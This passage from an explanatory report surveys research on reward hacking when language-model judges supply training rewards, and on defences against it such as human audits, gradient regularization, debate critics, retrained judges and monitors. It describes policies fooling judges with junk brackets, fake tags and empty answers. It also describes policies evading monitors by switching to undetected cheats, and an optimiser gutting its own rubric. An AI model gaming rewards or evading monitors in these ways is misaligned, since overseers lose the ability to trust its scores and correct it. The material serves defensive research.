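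| Share reviewed | Reviews | Hours of work | Reviewers for an 88-minute run | Reviewers for a 22-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77 | 6.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 768 | 64 | 44 | 3 |
| 10% | 7,680 | 640 | 437 | 29 |
| 26% | 19,968 | 1,664 | 1,135 | 76 |

The last row uses the share of multi-step questions that the judge left undecided at a 20% error target. A large company could afford three reviewers around the clock, but hardly 76 for a single small run. In practice, the number of available reviewers limits how many cases the judge can pass on, so the company has to accept a higher error target.

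Five minutes per review is also optimistic for long tasks. The experts who labelled the Who&When failures needed about 27 minutes for each one. At that pace, 768 reviews would take about 350 hours.

### Confident mistakes never reach a person

If human reviewers saw only the cases where the judge's confidence was lowest, they would never see a trick that passed with high confidence, however many reviewers there were.

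The number of uncertain cases can fall while training goes wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that trained on very hard problems, with its own most common answer to each as the reference. That answer was nearly always wrong. The share of attempts that agreed with it rose to almost 100% while accuracy fell to zero. The reward came from a vote rather than a judge, but a system that sent disagreements to human reviewers would have sent fewer cases as the model got worse.

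Some reviews therefore have to go to outputs chosen at random, whatever the judge's confidence. If an exploit appears in a share q of outputs, the chance that n random checks include at least one example is

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an exploit appears in 5% of outputs, a random sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of including it at least once. Checking 60 outputs takes five hours at five minutes each. For the same chance, an exploit in 1% of outputs requires 299 checks, and one in 20% requires 14. If the reviewer recognizes the exploit only 60% of the time, the chance of finding the 5% exploit in 60 checks falls to 84%.

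The timing of reviews matters as much as their number. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a flaw could go from occasional to nearly universal within about 50 steps, so an audit at the end of a run would come too late. The budget of 768 reviews allows a 60-output audit every 25 steps, which uses 720 reviews and leaves 48 for uncertain cases. Auditing every 50 steps would leave 408, but a flaw could then become nearly universal between two audits.

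Developers can get more from each human check by sampling the outputs that the judge accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of all outputs, and 5% of all outputs contain a trick that it always accepts. The trick then appears in a quarter of the accepted outputs, and 11 random checks of those outputs have about a 95% chance of including it. Some checks should still go to rejected outputs, because otherwise nobody would notice if the judge were rejecting good ones.

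### How much does trusted feedback help?

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one on either every tenth or every second training step.

| Flaw in the usual checker | Perfect checker every 10 steps | Perfect checker every 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One that had caused a plateau | Mostly a delay | Mostly a delay |
| One that had caused a collapse | Collapse, slightly slower | No collapse |

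In most cases the policy kept using the trick but combined it with correct arithmetic. Once every output contained the trick, the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect checker. A developer who relied on this method would get a policy that can do the task but still uses the trick.

Software supplied the perfect verdicts, which takes almost no effort for sums. In a run of 500 steps with 256 outputs each, checking the outputs from every tenth step takes 12,800 verdicts, or about 1,070 hours of human work at five minutes each. Checking every second step takes about 5,330 hours. People can't review at that rate, so the experiment is better evidence for adding a second automatic checker than for hiring reviewers.

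Wang and colleagues asked whether fewer labels would do if developers chose them well. Their policies also learned from a majority vote, this time among eight answers to each mathematics problem. The team could replace the vote with the known answer for 20% of the problems. They measured the value of a label by how much it would change the update:

gap = √(sum over answers of (advantage with the right label − advantage with the vote)²)

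Labels are most useful when the policy can find the right answer but usually doesn't. Suppose that, of eight sampled answers, five are 12, two are 15 and one is 9. If 15 is correct, training on the majority vote reinforces the five wrong answers and discourages the two right ones, and the gap between training on the vote and training on the correct label is 5.3. If all eight answers are wrong, the correct label would only cancel the update, and the gap is 2.8.

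Calculating the gap requires the right answer, so the method, CARE, trains two small networks to predict the gap from features such as the spread of answers and the model's internal activity. CARE keeps the votes that look reliable, requests labels for the doubtful problems with the largest predicted gap, and drops the rest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels | 1.7-billion policy | 4-billion policy | 8-billion policy |
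|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote only) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, where answers disagreed most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, with the largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Training collapsed when the labels went to randomly chosen problems and when they went to the problems with the most disagreement. CARE prevented the collapse. The table understates the difference because it uses the best version from each run, and the collapsing runs had often done well before they failed.

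Targeting explains only part of CARE's lead, because CARE also dropped doubtful problems, while the other methods that labelled 20% of problems trained on every vote. Those methods improved when they used only the labelled problems. For the smallest policy, even choosing problems by the true gap did no better than choosing at random as long as the bad votes stayed in. But targeting did help, since CARE got worse when the team chose which problems to label at random.

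These results differ from those of Xu and colleagues, who found that sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge worked better than sending random pairs. Their reward model mostly made scattered errors on unfamiliar text, whereas the policy in the majority-vote runs reinforced its own mistakes, and its answers agreed on the worst ones.

No published study appears to have had people review a judge's verdicts as part of a training loop like this. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies doesn't include human review in its table of remedies, and Xu and colleagues mention it only as a possible extension. Earlier studies chose which comparisons people should label, but mainly to train reward models more efficiently. The experiments on trusted feedback all used answer keys, software or stronger models, which respond at once and don't get tired.

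### What should a reviewer's verdict change?

When a reviewer finds a wrong verdict, the finding is more useful as evidence about what has gone wrong than as a way to correct that one reward. Correcting the reward is the simplest response, but it does very little about an exploit. If people check a random 1% of outputs, they correct about 1% of the exploit's rewards, so its average reward falls from 1 to 0.99.

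| What the reviewer finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| An isolated error with no pattern | That output's reward |
| The judge repeatedly misapplies a criterion | The judge's instructions or training, then its thresholds |
| The judge follows the rubric, but the rubric omits a serious fault | The rubric |
| The reference answer is wrong | The reference, and every score that used it |
| The policy already relies on the exploit | The judge or rubric, and the policy itself, by returning to an earlier version |

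Even after the judge is corrected, the policy may produce no right answers to reinforce, so developers may need to return to an earlier version and lose some real progress. After training with the "python" flaw, one of Egashira and colleagues' policies solved 0.6% of problems. With four attempts per problem, only about 2.4% of problems would get a right answer, and the rest would give no training signal even with a perfect judge. If developers saved a copy of the policy at each audit, they would have a recent version to return to.

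*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), on a recommendation system, describes a slower review that takes place at major version updates. Experts label recent outputs, and the developers compare those labels with the judge's. If the judge has become much less accurate, they retrain it on the new labels. This keeps the human work manageable, but a policy could exploit the judge for a whole version before anyone checked.

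### What to do with the reward while a case waits

Pausing training for a five-minute review would leave expensive processors idle, so the training software needs a rule for handling outputs still under review. Suppose the judge accepts one of eight answers, rejects six and marks the eighth as uncertain.

| Temporary treatment of the unsure answer | Its advantage |
|---|---|
| Score of 1, as if accepted | +1.73 |
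| Score of 0.5 | +0.90 |
| Score of 0, as if rejected | −0.38 |
| Left out of the group | None |

A score of 0.5 would reward a doubtful answer, because the group's average is only 0.19. On a hard prompt, giving every doubtful answer 0.5 would train the policy to write doubtful answers. Leaving the answer out avoids this, and this option has some support from Wang and colleagues, who got better results without the doubtful votes. However, the policy then learns nothing from an unusual but correct solution until someone has reviewed it.

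Software could apply the reviewer's verdict later, but the policy will have changed by then. The clipping rule limits how much an old answer can contribute once its probability has shifted. A late verdict is still useful for checking the judge and resetting its thresholds, since neither has to happen in the same training step.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Escalation sends people the cases they also find hardest. In *Trust or Escalate*, an average of 90% of people chose the majority answer on cases the judges decided, but only 82% did on cases where the judges abstained. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a study of reward hacking, two people checked language-model judges and agreed with each other on 93% of 120 items. Their agreement was much weaker on the two hardest categories, where they read a policy's reasoning. It was 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0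 is chance and 1 is perfect, though these figures are rough because each category had only 15 items.

A single reviewer's verdict on a hard case can therefore be wrong too. Asking three people about each case would make the verdicts more reliable, but the budget of 768 reviews would then cover only 256 cases. When reviewers disagree, for example about whether an explanation is plain enough, the split between them may be more informative than the majority vote.

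*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement already in use for conversations with business agents. A reviewer labels a sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, so the verdict can't influence them. If the two agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. The company also tests its reviewers on conversations with known labels, and when agreement drops, it investigates both the reviewers and the judge.

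This arrangement saves the most skilled people for disputed cases, but it does not catch mistakes that the first reviewer and the judge share. Those mistakes are most likely when an output is persuasive and wrong, as with the honest-sounding account that nearly led peralice to overrule correct graders. If reviewers' verdicts became a regular part of the reward, the model could learn to exploit the reviewers' errors as well.

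## What else can limit or catch exploitation while training runs?

Human reviewers can check only a small share of a run's outputs, so developers also need safeguards that work automatically at every update. The most familiar is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its reference copy and so limits good changes as well as bad ones.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows both the benefit and the drawback in experiments that trained two Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics. A rule checked the final answer in some runs, while in others a small judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and scored the policy's work from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

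| Limit on training | 0.5 billion, rule | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, rule | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With no limit, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had begun to fill its answers with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which misled the judge even though it was given the correct answer.

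The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing. But when the reward came from the rule, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points. This is why *GLM-4.5* and *Olmo 3* left it out for tasks that rules can score, while *Kimi* kept it to stabilise training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that stopping training early has much the same effect as a KL penalty, but developers have to know when to stop. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that developers can't tell when true performance peaks without correct answers to compare with. The geometric stopping rule described earlier requires quantities that are hard to measure for a language model.

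Stopping a run at the right time also doesn't replace other limits. In a test on chat prompts, the gradient regularization team stopped every run early, using a larger model's comparisons to decide when. With no other limit, a policy with 3 billion parameters won only 44.2% of comparisons with reference answers. It won 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

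The gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each of the policy's weights, how quickly the average score changes as that weight changes. *Gradient regularization* penalises its size, so training maximises

average score − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The idea is that many exploits sit on narrow peaks in the reward. The judge may give a 5 to one jumble of brackets and a 1 to a slightly different jumble, whereas a sound solution keeps its score when the wording changes a little. Near a narrow peak, small changes to the weights change the score a lot, so the gradient is large and the penalty pushes the policy away from it.

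To apply the penalty, the software calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two shows which way leads to flatter ground. Both calculations use the same answers, so the penalty adds little time. In one set of runs the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

In the run with the small judge, the gradient grew just as the exploitation began, which fits the theory and suggests that developers could also use the gradient's size as a warning sign. The mathematical argument is weaker support because it assumes that outputs vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, and text doesn't. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy come from one run per setting.

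The method also depends on exploits being narrow. The paper warns that if a judge gives undeserved high scores across a broad region, the penalty could lead the policy into it, and the small gradient there would be falsely reassuring. The paper reports no such case. Favoring confident prose might create one, because thousands of different confident sentences could earn the same bonus.

### Giving the judge an opponent to hear

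Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, leave the judge unchanged but also give it a critique of each solution. The policy writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model, with different instructions, then argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favor the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

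The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the judge saw only the solution, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the judge alone. The plateau matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

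The critic also trains against the judge, so it can exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every prompt, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a set length, which worked for limits of up to 150 words. They think a critic will usually end up exploiting the judge unless developers impose a restriction like this. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. All the tests used mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific wrong line, but a decisive objection is harder to define for other kinds of writing, such as a condolence letter.

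### Retraining the judge on known tricks

Another option is to retrain a judge on texts that have fooled it. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, collected short texts that judges wrongly accept as answers, then built 10,000 training examples for each judge. Half were correct answers, and the rest were examples the judge should reject, including the short texts alone, the same texts inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers.

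Li and colleagues tested the retrained judge by training a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 competition problems. The judge was Qwen3-30B, with ten runs using the original version and ten using the retrained one. Each run produced 8,000 outputs, and they counted it as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted per run, mean | 655 | 42 |
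| Wrong outputs accepted per run, median | 168 | 40 |
| Share of accepted outputs that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs that ended with very short answers | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A few very bad runs inflate the first mean, so the medians better reflect the typical improvement. On easier school problems, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the retrained one.

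The retraining also helped against empty answers, a trick it had not covered. Across both sets of problems, 88% of the wrong outputs that the original judge accepted were empty. The retrained judge accepted 74 empty answers in all, down from 11,594.

Retraining only partly fixed the judges. When Li and colleagues searched again, the new texts fooled four retrained judges on 8.75% to 31% of problems. The rate for the judge in the table was about 10%, compared with only 0.4% on texts held back from the first search. A developer who tested the judge only on those held-back texts would have thought it much safer than it was. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated rounds of searching and retraining bring the rate down to a harmless level.

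The variety of the texts mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues sorted the texts into nine kinds. Another judge wrongly accepted answers on 4% of problems after retraining on ten texts that covered all nine kinds, compared with 98% after retraining on the ten texts that had fooled other models on the most problems.

Choosing a judge that already resists these texts does not guarantee protection either. One judge built to check answers wrongly accepted them on fewer than 4% of problems, yet all five runs that used it for rewards collapsed. When the policy left its answer unfinished, this judge worked out an answer in its own explanation and then approved the response.

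### Rules that outrank the judge

Wahi responded to the failures in the contract-review system by reducing the judge to an adviser. The new system, PROCTOR, still uses language models to improve an agent's instructions, but it splits up their powers. One model diagnoses the failed cases, a second drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can run tests or apply anything. A coordinating agent does that, under two conditions:

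apply a change only if M = 1 and T = 1

keep it only if new pass rate ≥ old pass rate

M is 1 if the draft passes every mechanical check, and T is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The Teacher can block a draft that passes the mechanical checks but can't override a failed check. For example, a check that the instructions still contain a rubric would have stopped the optimiser that replaced the rubric with a placeholder.

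The system also keeps a fixed set of held-out cases that the three models never see. It raises a warning when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. Most of Wahi's suites were small, and rerunning a suite could change the result by one case, so chance alone could trigger or hide the warning.

Wahi's other safeguard is to plant cases that no honest agent can pass. Suppose the recorded answer to one contract case is a clause number that someone chose at random. An agent that reads only the contract has almost no chance of naming it, so a perfect score on the suite is evidence that the agent has seen the answers. This safeguard works best for detecting leaked answers. An agent that raises its score by using keywords the judge favors may still fail the planted case, and would then look honest.

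Some failures remain possible. The Teacher is itself a language-model judge and has the same weaknesses. After a rejection, the drafting model gets up to three attempts and can see the earlier objections. Wahi concedes that it may learn to satisfy the Teacher instead of solving the problem. For the suites with free-form answers, a judge also determines the pass rate in the second condition, so the mechanical comparison still depends on a judge's scores. A wrong reference label can also get through, like the one that led the earlier optimiser to delete correct tax rules.

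PROCTOR edits instructions and doesn't train a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is a fixed rule that sets the reward to zero whatever score the judge gives, such as Rahman and colleagues' requirement that a solution contain exactly one final answer. A rule against empty answers would have removed most of the wrong acceptances in Li and colleagues' runs with almost no downside. But a policy may soon switch to another trick, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin found, and each rule has to suit a particular task. Gupta and Joshi describe one success of this kind, a redesigned checker for logic puzzles that kept the training reward and the true reward almost equal.

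### Finding exploitation in the logs

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't prevent exploitation, because developers can pause a run and return to an earlier version. Wang and colleagues, who added known biases to a judge in CHERRL, built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. For each output, the agent is given only the training step, the prompt, the text and the score. It can search the log, run calculations on it and reason about the results. It then reports when exploitation seems to have begun.

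According to Gupta and Joshi, the agent flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the added bias. That is encouraging, but six runs is a small sample. A detector that catches only 61% of such runs would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. The added biases were also large, and the favored feature spread quickly in most of the runs. Subtler cheating is harder to spot. In a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, letting a language model compare ten attempts side by side raised its score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Its score stayed between 0 and 0.4 for cheats that depend on the meaning of the code.

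Developers can also test the judge by altering an output and scoring it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an answer with a new layout and the same content, and five with changed content and the same layout. If F is the average drop in score when the layout changes and C is the average drop when the content changes, then

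G = F / (F + C)

A high G means that the score depends more on bullet points and headings than on what the answer says, and the test flags the answer if G passes a threshold. For a clear summary that people rated almost as highly as the judge did, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was 0.35. For a repetitive summary full of bullet points, F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, because the judge preferred the versions with changed content. The formula then gives 1.63, which is outside the paper's defined range of 0 to 1, so G needs careful interpretation when C is negative.

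The full detector combines this test with two others. One tracks the judge's agreement with people, and the other looks for right answers that rest on bad reasoning. On 1,200 pairs of answers that people had labelled, 74.2% of the detector's flags were correct, and it found 78.6% of the gamed answers. These headline figures match the best of eight combinations of task and judge, and the lowest were 70.1% and 73.7%. In runs with ten checkpoints, the detector typically flagged a problem three checkpoints before people noticed a decline.

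The share of correct flags would be much lower at the start of an exploit, when few answers are gamed. About 17% of the labelled answers were gamed, and the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the honest ones. If only 2% of a policy's answers were gamed, about one flag in five would be correct at the same error rates. A sudden rise in flags is then more informative than any single flag.

Akter and colleagues also used the detector during training. When it detected exploitation, the software switched judges, penalised formatting or filtered the data. Together, these responses raised the rate at which people preferred the policy's answers by 8.3 points. The layout test would probably miss self-praise or an invented fact, because changing the layout removes neither. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's gradients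 instead of its text, since written reasoning can seem plausible even when the model is exploiting a loophole.

### Penalties from a second model

Once a detector, or *monitor*, flags an output, the obvious response is to take away its reward. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and the monitor catches a share c of cheats but also wrongly flags a share f of honest successes. If success earns 1 and a flagged output earns 0, cheating pays less than honest work when

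1 − c < p × (1 − f)

With c = 0.9 and f = 0.1, honest work earns more reward on average than cheating when the policy solves more than 11% of problems. If the monitor catches only half of the cheats, that threshold rises to 56%.

This arithmetic holds only if c stays the same during training, but penalising flagged behavior can teach a policy to avoid the flag instead of the behavior. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied how often this happens and which monitors remain effective. They used programming, medical chat and biography writing, three tasks on which Qwen3-4B learns to cheat without being prompted to, and repeated every experiment ten times.

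On the programming task, Wong and colleagues tried a language-model judge with 235 billion parameters and a small network that reads the policy's internal activity. Most runs still ended in cheating with either monitor. They also built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Under the 90% monitor, the average reward was about 0.8 for cheating and 1.25 for an honest attempt, and the policy had no pattern of errors to learn. A monitor with random errors can therefore work better than a more accurate one with predictable errors.

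Several design choices helped:

- Adding easier problems reduced cheating with and without a monitor. The inequality predicts this, because easier problems raise p.
- More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason first helped one model and hurt another, so it isn't a dependable fix.
- Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating, but they also made evasion more likely, because the monitor's verdict then dominated the reward.

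When Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks, cheating stayed at the level seen before training under some designs. The model they trained was small and answered without writing out its reasoning, so larger reasoning models may respond differently.

A milder response is to reduce the advantage of suspicious outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that identified a pattern in a policy's internal activity associated with cheating, then reduced the advantage of outputs that showed it strongly. Cheating fell from 99.9% of outputs to 24.9%, but the policy still solved only 12.0% of programming problems, up from 1.2%.

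### Learning the exploit and then deleting it

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a monitor without letting it affect any output's reward. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard. Training then works like this:

1. The policy writes outputs with both sets switched on, and the usual reward scores them.
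2. If the monitor doesn't flag an output, the update changes both sets.
3. If the monitor flags an output, the update changes only the discard set, with double strength.
4. The policy also practises with only the keep set switched on, usually on a separate task that offers no way to cheat.
5. After training, the developers delete the discard set.

A flagged cheat keeps its full reward, so the policy gains nothing by hiding it, but the software leaves flagged outputs out of the group average. Suppose two of eight outputs are flagged cheats that score 1, one is an honest success that scores 1, and five score 0. The average without the cheats is 1/6, so the honest success scores 0.83 above it. With the cheats included, the average would be 3/8, and the honest success would score only 0.625 above it.

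Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with a number puzzle in which the model also returns the program that tests its answer. The model could cheat in three ways, and they let the monitor detect only one. When they penalized flagged outputs, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in undetected ways about 26% of the time, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

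With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of outputs during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after Ward and colleagues deleted the discard set. On a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they updated both sets on every output and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

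It is less clear why cheating that the monitor never flagged also failed to appear. One possible explanation is that a policy already earning high rewards from a detectable cheat gains little from finding another, much as Lyu and colleagues saw policies settle on one trick. This can't fully explain the result, because GRAFT also worked on a fixed set of recorded examples, where the model had nothing to find. In that experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheats. When they later instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of them. This was a single run, and the results were much less clear without the instruction to cheat.

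In six simpler tasks with a very small model, GRAFT reduced cheating more than any alternative, but it often improved the intended skill less than a penalty did. Some of the intended skill may end up in the parameters that developers delete. If the policy comes to cheat on every output, there are no honest outputs left to reinforce. GRAFT can also fail if undetected cheats have little in common with detected ones.

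Ward and colleagues used simple rules as the monitors in their reinforcement learning tests and didn't try a language-model judge. They also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice. The main practical obstacle is that someone has to recognize at least one form of the cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tested a version that needs no labelled examples, but it suppressed only about 63% of the cheating.

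Few of these remedies have a long track record. In a search that ended in September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Each study tested its defence on only one task or a few models.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Tested inside training? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Exploits far from the starting policy | Yes, with a language-model judge |
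| Early stopping | Decline after a peak | Yes, but it needs a trusted signal |
| Gradient regularization | Exploits that depend on exact wording | Yes, with a language-model judge |
| Trained critic | Mistakes the judge misses alone | Yes, on mathematics |
| Retrained judge | Known tricks and similar ones | Yes, mainly with one policy and judge |
| Mechanical checks and planted cases | Broken instructions, leaked answers | Wahi's system only revised instructions |
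| Log-reading agent | A habit that spreads during a run | On logs from six exploited runs |
| Evaluator Stress Test | Scores that depend on layout | Yes, at checkpoints |
| Monitor penalty | Cheating that the monitor can detect | Yes, and simple versions mostly failed |
| GRAFT | Undetected cheating related to detected cheating | Yes, with rule-based monitors |
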